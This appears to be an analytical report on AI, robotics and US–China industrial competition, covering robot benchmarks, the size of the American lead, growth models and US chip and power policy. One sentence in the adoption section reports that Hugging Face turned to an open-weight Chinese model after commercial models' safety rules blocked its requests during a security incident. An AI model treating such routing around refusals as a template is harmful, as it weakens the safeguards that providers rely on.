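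Sorting brackets is also easier than much other work. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), coverage of the same release by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives results for individual tasks. The model closed a toolbox lid in 93 percent of attempts, took down a hanging mug and put it on a table in 75 percent, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52 percent. But the previous model had never managed the toolbox or dustpan task.

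### Language models as robot operators

General-purpose language models can now control robots, although their developers didn't build them for it. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave each model a simulated G1 humanoid and ten household and industrial tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

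OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra made no mistakes when playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

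Robots are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time. That share took a year to rise from 17 to 25 percent, then reached 43 percent in the three months to November. Playground projects that, at this pace, the best system will complete 90 percent of the most difficult tasks on one prominent real-robot test within a year. However, Playground sells robot evaluations, and three months is a short period to extrapolate from. The paper also reports that robots are still slow.

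How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they drive the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to handle the movements. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, notes that language models are also slow to respond between commands, and that older robotic systems may be more reliable for dangerous work. Using a fast controller for the movements and a slower model for the decisions would ease both problems, and Google used this arrangement at Mercedes.

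### How much work needs hands

An industrial explosion would require robots to do only some of the jobs that people do now. In a later part of his series, Binder asks which jobs those are and whether an AGI would know what machines to build for them. He starts from his input-output model of an economy that uses its output to make more machines. Consumer goods and most services nearly disappear from that economy, so it needs few waiters, teachers or lawyers. Most of the remaining jobs are in construction, machinery and other heavy industry.

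Binder then used the O*NET survey to break these jobs into tasks, and weighted each task by the number of people who do it.

| What the task requires | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the task is no longer necessary, or only a remote worker | more than half |
| Operating a machine such as a crane or a lorry | 6% |
| Reading instruments, measuring or inspecting | 8% |
| Movement and dexterity | 33% |

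The remote tasks are mostly paperwork, data collection and coordination, which an AGI could do by definition. Binder expects an AGI to learn to operate machines as people do, with extra sensors in place of a driver's eyes. Driverless taxis and mining lorries already do some of this work. For inspection, he proposes fixed or drone-mounted sensors.

About half of the work that needs movement and dexterity takes place in factories, where engineers can control the surroundings. Robot arms are already stronger and more precise than people, but planning their motions has been the obstacle. Setting up an arm for a job usually costs several times as much as the arm, so it pays only when the job hardly varies. An AGI could plan the motions and deal with exceptions itself. Another 32 percent of this work, including much of construction, takes place outdoors. Binder thinks outdoor work suits machines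 because it is mostly coarse and heavy, but he didn't check construction tasks one by one, so this is more a judgement than a finding.

The remaining 18 percent, about 6 percent of all the work, is installation, maintenance and repair. This work is the hardest to automate, because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places. Binder is least sure about work that people do by feel, such as reaching a connector behind a flange or a fastener inside a cabinet. Floppy materials are also difficult. Machines can cut, strip and join wires, but none can lay out a complete wiring harness. The laundry results at Artificial Analysis fit this pattern.

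Binder guesses that if companies had to automate everything today, they would fail at a few percent of the work. He expects people to do that work during the first years of expansion, while robots improve. This requires enough people with the right skills, and repairing an unfamiliar machine by touch takes more skill than most of the work on his list. AI could guide inexperienced workers through a headset, but they would still have to feel for the connectors themselves.

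### Rodney Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, thinks today's humanoid robots won't learn real dexterity. He argues that human dexterity depends on touch, which the hand senses through about 17,000 receptors in its skin. Developers mostly train humanoids on video and recorded movements, which contain no touch data. If he is right, more of the same training won't produce real dexterity.

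Binder accepts that no robot hand matches a human one, but he doubts that most work needs one that good. People with anaesthetised fingertips become clumsy but can still lift a full glass without spilling it. Some people who have lost an arm farm, weld and do construction work with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and gives them almost no sense of touch. So intelligence and eyesight can make up for a lot of missing touch, although the work may be slow, and these people can still feel the rest of their bodies.

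His other reply is that engineers can redesign the work. Builders can mount a screwdriver directly on a machine's arm, so the machine doesn't have to grip it. Factories can assemble whole power rooms and ship them as units, which reduces wiring on site. When something breaks, a robot can replace the whole module and leave the repair to a workshop. New equipment can have guide pins that align its parts automatically. Such redesign answers much of Brooks's objection for new factories, but less of it for the existing power stations, mines and steelworks that would have to supply the first ones.

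Recent experience also suggests that robots need a sense of touch less than experts thought. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges he considered beyond existing robots, and the company Physical Intelligence completed most of them within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson says he had expected robots to need force sensing to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but the company's robots did both with cameras alone. He has since set harder challenges.

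Results on harder tasks still partly support Brooks. An earlier DeepMind model succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Screwing a bulb in requires lining up the thread, which people do largely by feel. DeepMind says that handling objects with several fingers remains challenging. A poor sense of touch will therefore probably limit robots in repair work for longer than in production.

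### Humanoids or redesigned factories

Plans to make millions of humanoids assume that the robots will replace people in existing workplaces. A humanoid can use the same doors, stairs and tools as the person it replaces, so the owner doesn't have to rebuild the workplace. The alternative is to redesign the process so that it doesn't require a human shape, as manufacturers have been doing for decades.

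The second approach needs far fewer actuators. An arm like the UR5e has six joints, so the 29 million actuators in a million G1s would be enough for nearly five million arms, though they may not be the right size. An arm bolted to the floor also doesn't have to balance or carry a battery. Binder expects automated factories to use arms at fixed stations and simple wheeled robots to carry materials between them. Amazon already has more than a million mobile robots in its warehouses. Binder thinks the case for humanoids is strongest in maintenance and repair, where the machinery was designed around human bodies.

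China's lead in industrial robots therefore matters more than its share of a small humanoid market. SemiAnalysis describes a Xiaomi factory that makes a smartphone every second with no workers inside, and a factory in Guangdong where the robot maker KUKA uses robots to build robots. A KUKA director expects the time per robot to fall from half an hour to one minute. At that speed, a factory running nonstop would make about 526,000 robots a year, almost as many as the world installed in 2024, so the target is a better guide to the speed of a production line than to likely output.

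Factories like Xiaomi's work because the product and surroundings hardly vary. They suit small batches and custom orders poorly because engineers would have to keep reprogramming the line. Better AI would reduce that reprogramming, and countries that already have many robot arms could benefit first by upgrading the arms' software, though some older arms lack the necessary cameras or controllers.

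### Whether more robots produce better software

Investors and robot companies often claim that a company that sells more robots collects more data, uses it to train better software and then sells still more robots. If this is true, China's lead in the number of robots deployed could become a lead in robot intelligence that latecomers would find very hard to close.

The claim starts from a real shortage of training data. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that robots have nothing comparable to the internet text that language models learned from. Google once ran 14 robot arms for 3,000 hours just to teach them to grasp objects reliably. Specialised training can also still beat general intelligence. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on a simulated contest in which four leading language models easily beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding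 space. But all four lost to a specialised model called Paimon at manipulation tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles.

In Playground's rankings, however, two language models now place above every dedicated robot model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also cite two studies in which Astra beat the best specialised models at manipulation. The general-purpose models learned mostly from text and images, and American developers have plenty of both. If general ability transfers this well to robots, a large fleet is less of an advantage.

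Even where robot data is essential, a laboratory can collect it with a few machines instead of relying on robots sold to customers. In the usual method, which Holson describes, a person guides a robot through a task hundreds of times and a model learns to imitate the recordings. Most of China's industrial robots repeat the same programmed motion all day, so a model would learn very little from their data. Realistic simulation would let a model practice without any robots. Today's simulators reproduce contact between objects too poorly for many tasks, but improving them mostly takes programming and physics, which AI already does well.

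None of these sources measures how much a robot model improves as its maker's fleet grows, and the claim can't be settled without that measurement. Large fleets will probably help most with rare failures, which seldom show up in a laboratory but must be fixed to get from 96 percent reliability to 99.99 percent.

The evidence that a nearby supply chain improves the hardware is better. SemiAnalysis compares two drones from 2016. The American company GoPro designed its Karma in California and relied on factories in Asia, so each new version probably took several weeks. DJI, in Shenzhen, could get almost any part from local factories within hours. DJI's drone cost $100 less and its battery lasted 50 percent longer, while GoPro had to recall the Karma because some lost power in flight. DJI now has over 80 percent of the world market for commercial drones. Factors including low prices and an early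 start also contributed to its success. Still, robot makers go through the same cycle of building, breaking and redesigning, and each round is shorter if they can get a new actuator the same day.

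## How the two pictures rank the United States and China

The software-led picture favours the United States, whose developers have the best models. Better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, so a small lead could grow into a large one. The hardware-led picture mostly favours China. If AI makes intelligence cheap everywhere, the advantage goes to the country that can build the most factories, power stations and robots. The case for the United States fails if China can copy American advances faster than they accumulate. China's larger industrial base would not be decisive if the United States automated its own industry early enough to make up for the difference.

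### The length of the American lead

Since 2023, every model that has set a new high on the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models were seven months behind on average over that period, with a gap of four to 14 months. Dan Wang's estimate of six to nine months fits that average. Similarly, in April 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier based on its own test.

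These figures are less exact than they look, because developers release models months apart and two models rarely get the same score. Suppose a new Chinese model scores 150, and American models scored 148 ten months ago and 153 six months ago. The lag is six months if measured from the better American model and ten months if measured from the weaker one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to the results and measure the distance between them.

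The lag also depends on the task. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treats the release as a reset of the whole race. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was far behind US models at exploiting software flaws. The size of that gap is uncertain because CAISI estimated K3's cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks.

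Some reports give the gap as a percentage. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". Stanford's AI Index had already put it at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Such percentages depend on where the scale starts, and a small one can still mean a delay of months. Epoch AI equates an eight-point gap on its index, about 5 percent of GPT-5.2's score, with roughly four months.

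### How the lead leaks

Those four months are the average lag of the best open-weight models behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

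A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. At double the pace, a 5.5-month lag covers as much progress as an 11-month lag did before.

Chinese developers also learn from American models directly. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, which saves much of the cost of starting from scratch. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Announcements alone can also help competitors. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that OpenAI made reasoning models much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 with a graph of how computing power improved its answers.

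According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, American AI companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023 and ten times as much in 2025, yet the gap between their models narrowed. Rhodium credits better algorithms, distillation, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, but it can't tell how much each contributed. If distillation and rented chips matter most, the United States could widen its lead by cutting them off. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, which would still be within the range of the past three years.

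Talent mostly moves towards the United States. In Freedom Frequency, Wang writes that many Chinese researchers go there for the computing power and colleagues as well as the salaries. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May that China's gaps in talent, models and applications all come from its shortage of compute. A laboratory with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, so its researchers have fewer chances to learn. Part of the American lead in software therefore comes from its lead in hardware, and would shrink if China could make or buy enough advanced chips. Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to approach the best American ones.

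These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. American developers also have stronger models that they keep to themselves or share only with selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, so the real gap may be wider. Chinese companies can't distil these models because they don't have access to them. Mythos finds unknown software flaws on a large scale, and Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, called the result "one-way transparency", meaning that Americans could see the flaws in Chinese systems while the Chinese couldn't see those in American ones. Even so, Rhodium expected China to have a similar model within months.

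### Whether a small lead grows

Imitation shrinks a lead, but AI that does research can widen it. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models this contest between a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. If hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, the other two gaps change each year as follows:

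change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap

change in use gap = c × quality gap + e × use gap

The number a is negative if imitation erodes the leader's advantage faster than its better AI extends it, and positive in an intelligence explosion. The leader learns from using its AI (b), and better AI encourages wider use (c). The number e is negative because the follower gradually adopts AI too.

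Even when a is negative, the gaps grow if b × c is greater than a × e. Suppose imitation removes 20 percent of the quality gap each year and adoption removes 20 percent of the use gap. Then a and e are both −0.2, and a × e is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.3, b × c is 0.09, so the leader's advantage grows.

Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and *a* was positive in 96 percent of those runs.

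These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. He drew values of a evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which made a positive in about five runs out of eight. The leader reached a hundredfold advantage in nearly 80 percent of the runs with a positive a, but in only about 5 percent of the others. The length of the head start mattered less. Extending it from three months to two years hardly changed how often the lead faded, though it raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent when investment responded quickly.

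A lead of a few months could thus be decisive if software can sustain its own acceleration, but would usually fade or stay modest if it can't. However, Sytsma assumes the leader starts ahead in AI, AI use and hardware, whereas the United States leads in models and chips and China leads in robots and electricity.

A company can use AI for its own research without showing it to anyone. One commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks will fall sharply once AIs do the research, because no employee will know the important secrets and no human spy can join a company of AIs. They think even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or embargoed it. Using AI throughout an economy is riskier because every customer gives rivals another chance to copy it, so a country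 can probably protect a lead in research more easily than a lead in industrial automation.

### What nine months is worth in factories

If the United States starts automating its industry h months before China, and an automated economy doubles every d months, American output grows by a factor of 2^(h/d) before China starts. With a nine-month lead and a doubling time of one year, that factor is 2^0.75, or about 1.7.

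The China analyst Arthur Kroeber says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating* that China accounts for a third of world manufacturing. The American share is about half as large. If American output grows 1.7-fold before China's grows at all, the United States still produces only about 85 percent as much as China, and that ratio doesn't change if both then double at the same pace.

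The table shows how long a head start the United States would need to match China. The ninefold case is based on factory robots, of which China installed nine times as many as the United States in 2024.

| China's initial advantage | Output doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (manufacturing output) | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 3 times | 9.5 months | 19 months | 38 months |
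| 9 times (robots installed) | 19 months | 38 months | 76 months |

A nine-month head start would offset China's larger manufacturing output if the doubling time were nine months or less. Binder's more optimistic estimates, of four to eight months, would put the United States ahead. But the first doubling is much slower, taking 4.3 years in one of Binder's scenarios. At that average pace, nine months of growth adds only 13 percent.

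The head start becomes more valuable as growth speeds up. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* compares this to cyclists who reach a downhill stretch one after another. The time between them stays the same, but the distance grows. The advantage keeps growing only if the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the doubling time settles at one year, the advantage from a nine-month head start levels off at a factor of 1.7.

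In an extreme example from Forethought, a company has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital that doubles every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Forethought expects a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, but thinks much faster doubling is more plausible after a software acceleration. If capital doubled that fast, a lead in software could outweigh almost any industrial base.

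All these calculations assume that a lead in models becomes an equal head start in automation. The head start could be shorter, because China already has more of the factories and robots that AI would run and could start automating with slightly older AI. If the last obstacle to automation were a shortage of actuators, China might start first. The head start could be longer if the United States kept its best models at home while software progress accelerated. The manufacturing ratio is measured in dollars, which probably understates China's lead in physical volume, since many goods cost less there.

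### Losing the race to AGI and winning in industry

In Forethought's January 2026 podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance, and why such states might have a structural advantage. They also discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Economies have recently taken about 30 years to double, so a country with twice its rival's GDP would be where the rival could normally expect to be about 30 years later.

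An authoritarian state likely has an advantage in investment, because it can hold down consumption and put more of its output into new machines. At a maximum growth rate of 0.8 a year, a country that reinvests all of its output for two years, instead of half, more than doubles its relative output, while a nine-month head start multiplies it by only 1.8. An authoritarian government can also override local opposition to factories and power lines.

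Wang's essay describes China as an "engineering state" that can concentrate resources on enormous projects, and the United States as a "lawyerly society" that protects inventors and their wealth. He writes that China has 39 nuclear power plants under construction and the United States has none. But he sees weaknesses in the Chinese system. The heads of DeepSeek and other developers know that Beijing could turn on them as it turned on Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in 2020. The government wants them to buy Chinese chips even though American ones are better. Unemployment is high and consumption is weak, though weak consumption would matter less in an economy that used most of its output to build machines.

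A listener's comment on the episode raises another problem for central planning. AI might do a market's calculations well, but prices also reveal what people want and what they would accept for their work. A planner would need to find this out some other way. The problem would be smallest while the economy mostly built machines, and would grow once factories had to make consumer goods.

Forethought's essay gives another reason why winning the race to AGI might not bring industrial dominance. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, and American AI companies could earn a lot by selling to them. For example, an American AI might direct German workers in German factories to build robots, which would build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the gains. The US government could forbid such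 sales, but the customers might then turn to Chinese AI. American companies could still end up owning much of the machinery abroad and profiting from what it produces.

### Eight layers of technology

Rhodium compares China with a bloc it calls the G7+, which consists of the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. It scores both sides mainly on market share in eight layers of technology.

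| Layer | Rhodium's verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant | China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials |
| Energy | China leads | China has underused coal plants and fast-growing renewable power |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | G7+ companies lead in design, equipment and advanced manufacturing |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | American companies outspent Chinese ones ten to one in 2025 |
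| AI models | Parity | Chinese models trail in performance but lead in open-weight downloads |
| Connectivity | G7+ slight edge | Each side dominates its home market, and China has grown faster |
| Connected devices | China dominant | China makes more consumer electronics than all other countries combined |
| Applications and services | G7+ dominant | Nearly all large business software companies are in the G7+ |

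Weakness in one layer can cancel strength in another, so counting the verdicts wouldn't show who is ahead. Rhodium estimates that China's electricity could support 280 gigawatts of data centres with American chips in 2030. Huawei's system needs 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing, so with Chinese chips that electricity would support only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of data centres with American chips. The United States is vulnerable too, because China could slow American robot production by withholding rare-earth magnets, and a new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open.

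Much of the G7+ advantage lies outside the United States, since Nvidia's chips depend on Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean companies. Rhodium thinks China is the only country that could become largely self-sufficient in all eight layers, and argues that only a coalition can match China's scale.

Market shares are better evidence about today's products than about a period of rapid change. Rhodium notes that AI that improves itself could make the American advantage in compute more important. It also describes two versions of 2035, which it presents as the results of policy choices, not as forecasts. In one, the allies coordinate, and Chinese manufacturers can't sell enough abroad because important markets have closed to them. In the other, Washington alienates its allies, and China supplies networks, devices and AI services to much of the world.

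### Adoption, markets and allies

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution doubts that "race" is the right word. In The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, he says the United States and China have very different goals for AI. Beijing has set targets of more than 70 percent "penetration" for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets are vague and progress towards them would be hard to measure, but they show that the government cares about widespread use as well as building the best model.

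Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China may never have one company that beats the American leaders at everything. Dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, and each could lead in something different. One is Meituan, a food-delivery company that trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. With so many developers, China could stay near the frontier even if one or two failed. But spreading scarce compute among them could leave each with too little for the largest training runs, the problem Liang describes.

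Chinese developers have won customers abroad with cheap models that users can run themselves. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, partly by sending routine work to Chinese open-weight models. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 during a security breach after the safety rules of commercial models blocked its requests. Models from Chinese organisations made up 41 percent of downloads on the platform in 2025, compared with 31 percent for American ones.

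Popularity has brought in little money so far. CAISI reports that Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025. Users can also switch models easily, so downloads are weak evidence of lasting influence. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, argues that the most capable models matter less for consumer products than for businesses, which profit directly from greater intelligence. If he is right, American developers could keep the most valuable customers while Chinese models do most of the routine work.

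Dwarkesh Patel asked Kroeber about a formal division of this kind, in which China would lead in solar power, electric vehicles and batteries, and the United States in AI and chips. Kroeber thinks China would refuse, because it wants all of these technologies and believes it can have them. He also rejects comparisons with the Cold War. China's share of American trade peaked at 17 percent about ten years ago, while the Soviet Union's never exceeded about 1 percent.

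Allies would matter even more if growth accelerated as economies got larger. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. Suppose one economy is twice the size of another, and they start out growing at 50 and 25 percent a year. After one year, the larger will be three times the size of the smaller. But trade lets countries grow as a bloc, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, couldn't outgrow the other three-quarters if those countries traded with each other. China, with about a fifth, would have the same difficulty.

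The United States and its allies together produce more than half of world output, so in this model they could outgrow everyone else if they also stopped their technology from spreading. Forethought thinks that might be extremely hard. Governments would have to block profitable sales, and rivals could still take apart any chip or robot they obtained.

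## The industrial investment proposed for the United States

American governments and companies already plan to build much of what the country lacks according to the hardware-led view, but the sums reported in the news are mostly promises. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in chips alone, while the federal government's main grant programme for chips had paid out $13.1 billion by April 2026.

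### What the CHIPS Act has paid for

Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, after a worldwide shortage of chips. It gave the Department of Commerce $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States and $11 billion for research. The fullest account of the results is *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

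By mid-July 2026, Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion in grants to 24 companies for 49 projects, most of them chip factories. Payment is slow partly because most companies are paid in instalments as they reach milestones, such as finishing a building or installing equipment. By April, 11 companies had reached 24 milestones, all by their contract deadlines. Of the 125 milestones that remained, nine were running behind their expected dates.

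Intel is the exception. It has received $7.865 billion, or 60 percent of everything Commerce has paid. In August 2025, Commerce dropped Intel's remaining milestones and agreed to treat all six of its projects as complete once the company had spent as much as its award. Intel already had, so Commerce declared the projects complete, although this doesn't mean the factories are making chips. In return, the government received 9.9 percent of Intel's shares, then worth $8.9 billion. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* adds that the deal included a warrant to buy up to 240 million more shares under certain conditions. Taxpayers may make a profit, but the government gave up its main way to hold Intel to its original plans.

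The research money has achieved much less. Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion, including $7.4 billion for a national research centre, because it decided that the previous administration had set up the centre's operator illegally. GAO estimates that at least two years of planning were lost as a result. Commerce also cancelled or paused awards for advanced packaging, the step that limited the supply of AI chips until early 2025. Its newer awards include $150 million for xLight, a company developing a different light source for EUV lithography machines.

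A tax credit may matter more than the grants. It refunds 35 percent of a company's eligible spending on chip factories and has no overall limit, so $100 billion of eligible spending would earn $35 billion, more than all the grants together. But only projects that begin construction before December 31, 2026 qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. 2026 is also the last budget year with new money for the grants. Unless Congress extends the credit, most federal support for new chip factories will end that year.

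### Trade deals and company plans

The Trump administration has relied more on tariffs. It offers lower tariffs to countries whose governments or companies promise to invest in the United States. The January 2026 deal with Taiwan also rewards construction directly. While a Taiwanese company is building an American fab, it can import chips equal to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the special tariffs on chips.

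The table sets the largest announcements beside what had followed from them.

| Plan | Announced | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Arizona | $165 billion | One fab in production since late 2024, with others to follow |
| Micron's memory factories and research | About $200 billion | Construction under way in Idaho and New York |
| Trade deal with Taiwan | $250 billion from companies, plus $250 billion in credit guarantees | The company figure includes $100 billion that TSMC had already announced |
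| Trade deal with Japan | $550 billion for chips, energy and other industries | First projects, chosen in February 2026, worth about $36 billion |
| Tesla and SpaceX solar factories | 100 gigawatts of panels a year each | A goal that Elon Musk announced in January 2026, to take about three years |

Adding up these sums would count some money twice, and most of the spending would take many years. Micron's plan addresses the shortage of memory, which is now the most pressing one in AI chips. The largest of the first Japanese projects is a 9.2-gigawatt gas power station in Ohio, with as much capacity as about nine large nuclear reactors.

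The solar goal is the furthest from what exists. In 2025, American factories could assemble more than 50 gigawatts of panels a year but make only a few gigawatts of the cells inside them. A federal tax credit pays manufacturers 4 cents per watt for cells and 7 cents per watt for finished panels. A company that makes both in the United States gets 11 cents per watt, more than the 8 cents per watt that Casey Handmer gives as the price of panels before tariffs. Congress kept this credit in its 2025 tax law but set an early end to the credits for new solar farms, which buy the panels.

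### Power and the Carnegie model

Federal policy on data-centre power has concentrated on permits. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up approvals for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts and for their power supplies, and to make federal land available. *Special Compute Zones*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, called for similar measures. It proposed reviewing available land and appointing a single official to coordinate the work across agencies, with the aim of building five-gigawatt clusters.

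The best argument for giving priority to permits comes from *The Compute Coalition*, the June 2026 Carnegie paper by Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil. They modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, estimating its construction and running costs, its taxes and its revenue from computing over 12 years. They added a value for the business after that period and discounted future money by 6 percent a year. This valued the American site at roughly $10 billion. The table shows how much various changes would reduce that value.

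| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |

The cost of delay comes largely from the discount rate. If all the costs and revenues moved back a year, discounting at 6 percent would lower the project's value by 5.7 percent, close to the model's figure of about 5.5 percent. The model leaves out what a developer might lose by falling behind its competitors, so delay could cost a leading AI company considerably more. If stronger demand raised revenue by 5 percent, the project's value would rise by about 8.5 percent, a larger effect than any of the changes in the table.

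The Carnegie team estimates that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The United States ranks second for value, behind the Emirates. It would rank first if its projects took nine months less and fifth if they took a year more. A long war with Iran could push the Emirates down to sixth. These rankings are uncertain because the timelines rest partly on judgement. Recent American projects averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 with a grid connection, but the team raised these figures to 18 and 30 because it expected longer waits.

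Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite a forecast that AI data centres will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, and they argue that the United States can't build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Its grid is short of capacity, local opposition is growing, and some foreign customers will want or need computing in their own countries. They therefore propose a loose coalition of democracies. The United States, its main allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. But people and businesses already use that electricity, and several allies take longer to connect a data centre than the United States does. The coalition would add capacity quickly only if its members shortened those waits.

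Most of the paper's recommendations for governments at home would cost little:

- Give faster reviews to data centres that bring clean power, pay for grid upgrades or agree to use less electricity when supplies are tight.
- Charge for places in the queue for grid connections. Industry insiders say that two-thirds of data-centre requests disappear when developers have to pay.
- Let new power stations connect before every grid upgrade is finished, and limit their output when lines are full. Texas does this and connects them in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere.
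- Use tax incentives, loans or purchase guarantees for scarce equipment such as transformers, but only where a lack of investment is what limits production.

The paper opposes subsidised electricity and tax cuts for data centres, arguing that the industry is profitable enough to build without them. A tax cut can still affect where companies build. India's 20-year tax holiday could save a similar site more than $500 million, about as much as opening a year sooner would. The objection is that the public would pay for the tax cut, whereas a faster permit might cost the public almost nothing.

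### Robots, magnets and machine tools

Federal spending on robotics goes mainly to the magnets in robots' motors, and some of it comes from the CHIPS Act. The Commerce Department has awarded USA Rare Earth $277 million in grants and a $1.3 billion loan for a mine and processing plant in Texas and for metal and magnet factories in Oklahoma and South Carolina. It has also given Vulcan Elements $50 million for a magnet factory in North Carolina. The department took shares in both companies.

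In July 2025, the Defense Department used a purchase guarantee instead. It bought a $400 million stake in the mining company MP Materials, guaranteed a minimum price for its main rare-earth product and promised to find buyers for all the magnets from a new factory for ten years. With that factory, MP Materials plans to make about 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. At two to four kilograms per robot, that would be enough for 2.5 million to 5 million humanoids, though cars and weapons would need many of the same magnets. Unlike a construction grant, a price guarantee protects the company if Chinese producers cut their prices to drive it out of business.

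Reducers, ball screws and machine tools have received much less attention. The CHIPS grants went to chipmakers, suppliers of chip materials and packaging companies. In September 2025, the Commerce Department opened an investigation that could lead to tariffs on imported robots and industrial machinery. Such tariffs would help American robot makers but raise costs for American factories that buy foreign equipment. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy similarly object that tariffs on servers amount to a tax on building AI infrastructure in the United States.

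### Spending on data centres and on machinery factories

A reader's comment on an essay from the venture capital firm a16z compares the more than $600 billion that the largest cloud companies are spending on data centres this year with $3.9 billion for building factories that make machinery. The ratio is about 150 to one. The $600 billion figure is plausible, since the Carnegie paper puts this year's spending by the biggest American technology companies at around $670 billion. But that figure includes chips and servers, while the $3.9 billion covers only construction. The U.S. Census Bureau excludes both production machinery and data-centre servers from its construction figures.

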